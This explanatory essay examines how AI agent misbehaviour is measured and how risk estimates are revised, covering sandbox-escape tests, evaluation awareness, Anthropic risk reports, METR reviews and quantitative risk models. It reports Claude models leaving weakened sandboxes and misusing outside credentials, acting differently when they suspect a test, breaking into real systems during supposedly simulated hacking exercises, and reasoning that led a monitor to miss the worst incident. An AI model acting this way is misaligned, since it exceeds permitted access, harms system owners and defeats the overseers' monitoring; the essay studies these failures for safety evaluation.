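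Gray Swan argues that companies should aim for a cheating rate very close to zero because agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day. An agent that cheats at a rate of 0.8% would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent opportunities. The tracker's scenarios cannot measure how many opportunities arise in ordinary work.

### Temptation in a weakened sandbox

Anthropic ran a much larger test of a similar tendency before releasing Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. It put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox, and most of the tasks were impossible to solve without escaping it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos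 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

If the scenarios were independent, the standard error for a rate of 3.1% would be about 0.4 percentage points, so the difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 could be due to chance. The fall from 39% is far too large for chance to explain.

Two weeks later, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) presented a similar test. Siren gives a model a routine task in one of 26 flawed sandboxes, with something useful outside. According to Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, the flaws are easy to find, so the test measures whether a model chooses to leave rather than whether it can. Some messages urge the model to hurry or to search everywhere, but none gives it permission to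 leave the sandbox. A second, secure sandbox surrounds the first.

杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, explains that Anthropic distinguishes between trying to reach outside, using what is there, and using it without any reasonable authorisation. The measured rate of misbehaviour depends heavily on which of these is counted. Mythos 5.2 and the three Claude 5.5 models looked or tried to look outside in 21–32% of Siren's scenarios, but misused what they found in only 0.6–1.6%.

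| Model | Used outside material, November test | Misused outside material, Siren |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% | 25.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 12.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | between 0.6% and 1.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | between 0.6% and 1.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | between 0.6% and 1.6% |

Siren's roughly 1,700 scenarios share 26 sandboxes, so they are not independent. If results within a sandbox correlate at 0.1, the scenarios provide only as much information as about 230 independent ones. Even so, the gap between Mythos 5 and the newer models is too large to be due to chance.

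Anthropic doesn't fully understand the improvement. It had added examples of respecting boundaries to its training data, along with some training environments that reward models for respecting them. This training should also help in real use, but it could help most in situations that resemble the test, in which case the measured improvement would overstate the improvement elsewhere.

None of these percentages is a rate for everyday work, as Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) points out. The number of cases in real use depends on how often an agent meets such a temptation and how often it gives in. Suppose one real task in 100,000 presents one. Over a billion tasks, the newer model, at 3.1%, would produce 310 cases, and the older one, at 39%, would produce 3,900. O’Rahilly and Kaviani expect more capable models to find more ways out. If the newer model met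 such temptations 20 times as often, it would produce 6,200 cases, more than the older one, despite behaving better in the test.

In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that certain unwanted actions, taken to complete a user's task, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored in actual use. The same model used outside material in 21% of the sandbox scenarios. These figures are compatible because the monitored completions were mostly uneventful work, while Anthropic designed the scenarios to cause trouble. The figures also cover different behaviours, and the monitored rate excludes any actions the monitors missed.

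Small changes in conditions also affect the rate. When Anthropic described the sandbox and its rules in the model's instructions, attempts to reach outside fell by 68–96%, according to Clubic. The newest models then reached outside about 2% of the time or less, but Mythos 5 still did so in nearly a quarter of scenarios. When Anthropic also added a tool for reporting flaws and an automatic check on commands, misuse fell to 0% for five of the six models and 0.1% for Mythos 5. Finding no misuse in 1,700 independent scenarios would still be compatible with a rate of up to about 0.2%. Anthropic had also used Siren to tune the automatic check, so the results probably understate misuse somewhat.

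### When the model suspects a test

A model that suspects a test may behave differently from one that thinks its actions have real effects. Clubic reports that the four newest models in Siren raised the possibility of a test in 43–67% of scenarios, while the two older models did so in 29% and 36%. The newest models also behaved best, and the researchers do not know whether the models' caution came from suspicion or from training.

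A model that suspects it is being tested may misbehave less than it otherwise would, or more if it thinks nothing is real. *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026) cites O'Rahilly as saying that, in other Anthropic experiments, Claude sometimes kept to limits better when it believed a situation was real. That would fit the four incidents in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), in which Claude models broke into real systems after testers had told them they were in a simulation.

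A little algebra shows how much this uncertainty matters. If a model suspects a test in a share w of the runs, then

test rate = w × (rate when suspicious) + (1 − w) × (rate when unsuspicious)

If a model rarely suspects that it is being tested during real use, people need to know how often it misbehaves when it is unsuspicious. Suppose the model is suspicious in 60% of test runs and misbehaves in 3.1% of all test runs. If it never misbehaves when suspicious, its unsuspicious rate is 3.1% divided by 0.4, or about 8%. If it misbehaves only when suspicious, its unsuspicious rate is zero. The test alone is compatible with any rate from zero to about 8%.

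By the same reasoning, if models voice all their suspicions, suspicion explains only a small part of the recent improvement. Among the newest models in Siren, the highest misuse rate was 1.6% and the highest rate of voiced suspicion was 67%. Even if one model had both rates, it would have misused outside material in at most 4.8% of the scenarios where it voiced no suspicion. Mythos 5 misused it in 25.8% of scenarios.

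A model may suspect a test without saying so in its written reasoning. If a model misbehaved in 3.1% of test runs but privately suspected a test in 95% of them, its misbehaviour rate in the other 5% could be as high as 62%. There is no reason to think the true rate is close to that, but the model's written reasoning can't rule it out. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among the limitations of its case, the possibility that models are aware of being tested more often than the company believes.

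Anthropic looks for cases where a model suspects a test without saying so. In a separate set of audits of Mythos 5.2, an investigator used tools that read the model's internal activity, and an AI judge scored each transcript. The judge found that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that these figures don't show the direction or size of the effect on behaviour. The objection is fair, because the correction needed depends on whether awareness makes the model more careful or more reckless.

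Running more scenarios of the same kind would not narrow the range for the unsuspicious rate, because they would arouse the same suspicions as the old ones. A hundred times as many would cut the standard error on the 3.1% from 0.4 points to 0.04, but if w were 60%, the unsuspicious rate could still be anywhere from zero to 8%.

Comparing runs where the model suspects a test with runs where it doesn't is better but can still mislead. The most blatant traps probably arouse the most suspicion and also offer the strongest temptation, so a model could misbehave more when it is suspicious even if suspicion had no effect. Testers could avoid this problem by keeping the task and temptation the same, randomly assigning runs to a more or less realistic setting, and checking that the model's suspicion differs between the two. If misbehaviour changed with the setting, they would at least know whether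 to correct the published rate up or down.

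## How overall judgements of risk are revised

A model's rate of misbehaviour in a sandbox is only one part of a judgement about how dangerous it is. The judgement also depends on what the model can do, how often real use gives it a chance to do harm, whether safeguards stop it, and how bad the result is when they don't. In its simplest form, the judgement is a multiplication:

expected harm = N × A × T × F × H

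Here N is the number of chances to do harm in a year (the *exposure*), A is the chance that the model can do it, T is the chance that it tries if it can, F is the chance that the safeguards fail if it tries, and H is the average harm per case. For misuse, T depends on the people who use the model.

Suppose a company's agents meet a million tempting situations a year. The model behind them can do harm in half of those situations, tries to in one of every 10,000 where it can, and gets past the safeguards one time in ten. That makes five harmful cases a year. If a better model could do harm in every situation, there would be ten. If the original model got past the safeguards half the time, there would be 25.

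The factors can also change together. A more capable model may be better at getting past a monitor, so someone who raises only A after a new capability test could underestimate the change in risk.

Tests cover the factors very unevenly. Most measure A. Fewer measure T, and those use temptations that the testers designed. Testers learn about F mainly by attacking the safeguards. In March 2026, for example, METR published the results of a three-week attack on part of Anthropic's internal monitoring, which found several new weaknesses. Estimating N requires company usage records, which outsiders seldom see, and estimates of H rest mostly on expert judgement.

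More capability testing may therefore add little to a risk estimate. Suppose an evaluator knows A to within a factor of 1.5, but T, F and N only to within a factor of ten each. If the errors are independent, the product of the four is uncertain by a factor of about 55, and measuring A perfectly would reduce that only to about 54.

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tried to measure gaps in evaluation coverage. They had an AI judge match 194,955 questions from widely used benchmarks to the capabilities and tendencies that matter under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. In the first version of the paper, 53.7% of the questions concerned hallucination, the tendency to state falsehoods as fact, and 28.9% concerned discriminatory bias. The revised version reports averages across benchmarks, with 61.6% of the relevant questions concerning hallucination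 and 31.2% concerning unreliable performance.

The change of method alone could explain why bias lost second place, because a very large bias benchmark dominates a count of all the questions but has the same weight as any other benchmark in an average across benchmarks. Neither version found any questions on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

The audit probably exaggerates the gap because it counts questions. AISI's 32-step network attack would count as one item, the same as a multiple-choice question about bias. AI companies and government institutes also have their own tests for some of the neglected dangers. The audit is better evidence about popular public benchmarks, which clearly leave out much of what the code covers.

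### How much a passed test should change the estimate

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, which makes the odds one to nine. The model takes a safety test that 99% of safe models pass, but so do 80% of dangerous ones. If it passes, Bayes' rule gives

new odds = old odds × 0.80/0.99

When the model passes the evaluation, the estimated chance that it is dangerous falls from 10% to 8.2%. The pass is weak evidence of safety because most dangerous models would have passed too.

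A published result of ten passes out of ten on tests of this quality can support different estimates, depending on whether the tests are independent. If they are, each pass shrinks the odds by the same ratio, and the chance falls to 1.3%. If the tests are near-copies of one another, a model that passes one will almost certainly pass the rest, so the chance stays near 8.2%.

A failure changes the estimate much more than a pass does. Only 1% of safe models fail the test, compared with 20% of dangerous ones, so one failure multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by 20 and raises the probability from 10% to 69%. If a model passed nine independent tests and then failed the tenth, the probability would still be about 25%.

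Tests that look different can still share a weakness. Suppose half of all dangerous models recognise tests and behave well in them, so they pass 99% of the time, as safe models do. The other half pass 61% of the time, so the average for dangerous models is still 80%. Ten passes now lower the chance that a model is dangerous only to 5.3%, and further passes hardly lower it, because the dangerous models that remain pass as often as safe ones. Only a different kind of evidence could distinguish these models from safe ones, such as a test the model cannot recognise or a reading of its internal activity.

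These pass rates are invented. Evaluators can measure how often ordinary models pass, but it is harder to measure how often dangerous models pass because evaluators have few models known to be dangerous. They therefore have to argue that their tests would catch a dangerous model, and outside reviewers have disagreed with Anthropic about this more than once.

### Anthropic's ratings and METR's reviews

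*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as very low, though not entirely negligible. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR (2025) reviewed the report and thought some of its conclusions might be overconfident, but saw no significant risk of sabotage, partly because the models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, were not capable enough.

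Later reviews questioned particular steps in the argument. In March 2026, METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how well its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 would detect a problem, because the model might have recognised that it was being tested. In its May review of the February risk report, METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported a "very low" rating for the risk that its models would automate AI research with catastrophic results.

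Anthropic's next report, published in August, raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is. Anthropic allowed that the evidence might still support "very low". The new report covered newer and stronger models, chiefly Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2, so the rise was not strictly a revision of the earlier rating.

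Another change in the report was closer to a true revision. ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic retroactively raised its risk rating for help with known types of chemical and biological weapons after disclosing an eleven-month gap in a classifier, the software that screens for dangerous requests. The estimate rose because a safeguard had been weaker than the company thought, not because anyone had learned more about what the models could do.

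The risk rating for automated research was "low", but Anthropic had less confidence in it because models had saturated its best task-based tests. This saturation in effect reduced evaluation coverage, even though the tests were still in place.

The misalignment section of the report has eight main claims. Anthropic first argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to cause harm without anyone noticing. It then argues that the known forms of misalignment would do little expected harm and that severe, pervasive misalignment of an unknown kind is very unlikely. Other claims concern misalignment that appears only in some contexts, safeguards, and whether the company has considered enough routes to harm. The argument now starts with the models' limits, whereas the February report started with prior expectations and the alignment assessment.

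Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Experience with its earlier models and the alignment assessment each make it "unlikely", while experience with adversarially designed training and the details of how it trained these models each make it "somewhat unlikely". Together they support "very unlikely" if they are reasonably independent. If each cut the odds by two thirds, four independent reasons would lower a 10% chance to about 0.1%. If all four depended on one assumption, such as that a model cannot hide its aims during tests, they would count as a single reason and the chance would be about 3.6%.

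*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's best guess in October that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026. METR based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk.

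This last criticism is serious even though the two organisations agreed on the rating. If Anthropic's methods would probably produce a reassuring result whether the risk was low or high, that result should hardly change anyone's estimate. METR agreed with the rating mostly because of another part of the argument.

The internal version of the report included examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and so raised F in the formula. Readers of the public report know only from the review that F should be higher, and they cannot check by how much.

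The review was fairly lightweight, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any of their text, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Their agreement with Anthropic is still weaker evidence than an investigation with access to staff and raw data would have been.

METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These conclusions are compatible because an early warning is only useful if it comes before the risk is high.

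A risk judgement that rests on limited capability also goes out of date quickly. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of being able to carry out some harmful plan and its successor has a 50% chance. If nothing else changes, the expected harm is 50 times as great, and none of the evidence that reassured people about the first model applies to the second. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, addresses this by specifying the exact period it assesses, 16 February to 16 March. A rating based on strong safeguards could stay valid for longer if the safeguards kept up with the models.

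### Four incidents that the planned tests missed

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed the first three of the four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises that were meant to be simulated. A misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet.

Anthropic first considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models had repeatedly described their surroundings as simulated. If so, fixing the test environment would remove most of the problem, and estimates of T could stay about the same.

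By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning, discounting strong evidence that the systems were real, and had pursued the task recklessly. It also regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. Anthropic revised its judgement after analysing the same transcripts of the July incidents more closely.

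The incidents had their largest effect on Anthropic's view of how serious the consequences of these known flaws could be. It had described milder forms of both behaviours before, and it did not think it had found a new kind of misalignment. It found no sign that the models had coordinated with other agents, tried to evade oversight or pursued any goal beyond the exercise, and it still thought such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

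The estimate of the safeguards' effectiveness moved both up and down. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in the company's tests. But a new monitor that reads models' reasoning after the fact would have missed the worst incident, because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that no real system was involved. The two failures were linked, since the same biased reasoning made the model more likely to act and the monitor less likely to flag the action.

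Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. They had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no intended solution within its scope. More audits of the same kind would probably have missed the problem too, because repeating similar tests adds little information.

The company then built tests that recreate parts of the incidents. In one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The lower rate is encouraging, but it may not predict what they would do on a real network.

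The incidents also do not give a usable rate for everyday work. The three that Anthropic disclosed in July involved six runs out of about 141,000 transcripts searched, or one in 23,500. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident in transcripts the first search had missed. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found nothing else as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs in total, or one in 69 million, but very few of the 481 million transcripts put a model in a similar position.

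Tests modelled on an incident should help catch a repeat of it, but are less likely to catch an unexpected problem of a different kind. Anthropic expects its tests to have other gaps. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, with wide access to transcripts and staff, so the assessment may change again.

### Whether to put numbers on the risk

The nonprofit SaferAI has tried to express such judgements as calculations. Its *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each model breaks an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do.

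The models take scores on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, as inputs. Human experts, and AI models acting as experts, estimate what a given score implies for each factor. A program then draws thousands of sets of random values from the estimated ranges and multiplies each set together, which gives a range for the total. The results suggest attacks that are faster, more effective and able to reach more targets.

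Moderate increases in several factors can multiply into a large increase in expected damage. Suppose 100 groups each make four attacks a year, 5% of attacks succeed, and each success costs $1 million, so the expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups by 20%, the attacks per group by 25% and the success rate from 5% to 7%, the expected damage more than doubles to $42 million, although no factor rises by more than 40%.

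A risk model based on benchmark scores inherits every weakness of those benchmarks. Once AI models saturate Cybench, the estimated risk will level off unless SaferAI adds a harder test. Experts also have to judge what the scores imply about real attacks, and adding more benchmark questions would not make those judgements more certain.

Concordia AI, an organisation in Beijing, takes a less ambitious approach in its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring reports. It combines models' results on capability and safety benchmarks into a risk index for cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, and loss of control, and updates the results periodically. The index is useful for comparing models and following trends, but it does not estimate harm, because benchmark scores do not measure how many people use a model or how much damage a success would do. Adding new benchmarks can also change an old model's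 index, as it can with the ECI.

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* is sceptical of attaching probabilities to an AI catastrophe. It urges readers to examine the assumptions and mathematics behind claims that only seem precise. Its authors, who have spent much of their careers criticising predictions of environmental disaster, say they have no special knowledge of AI, but the point doesn't depend on any. With the factor of 55 from the earlier example, an estimate of five harmful cases a year would mean anything from one case in 11 years to 275 cases a year, so reporting only the five would be misleading.

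The uncertainty remains when a word replaces the number. When Anthropic's rating went from "very low" to "low", readers could not tell whether the company thought the risk had risen by a fifth or tenfold. Two people can agree that a risk is low when one means one in a hundred and the other means one in a million, and they may never find out that they disagree.

A judgement can also be made checkable without numbers. Anthropic's argument is mostly verbal, but because the company divided it into separate claims, METR could accept the rating and still reject much of the support for it. A single probability of catastrophe with no working would have given METR less to examine. Breakthrough Journal asks for scrutiny of the pathways to harm, and a calculation with its steps written out is easier to scrutinise than a number or word on its own.

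Numerical estimates, given as ranges, are easier to justify for individual factors than for the overall probability of a catastrophe, because the factors can be tested without waiting for a catastrophe to happen. A company that expects its monitors to miss one attempt in ten can stage a few hundred attempts and count the misses. A forecast that attacks will rise by 20% this year can be checked when the year ends.
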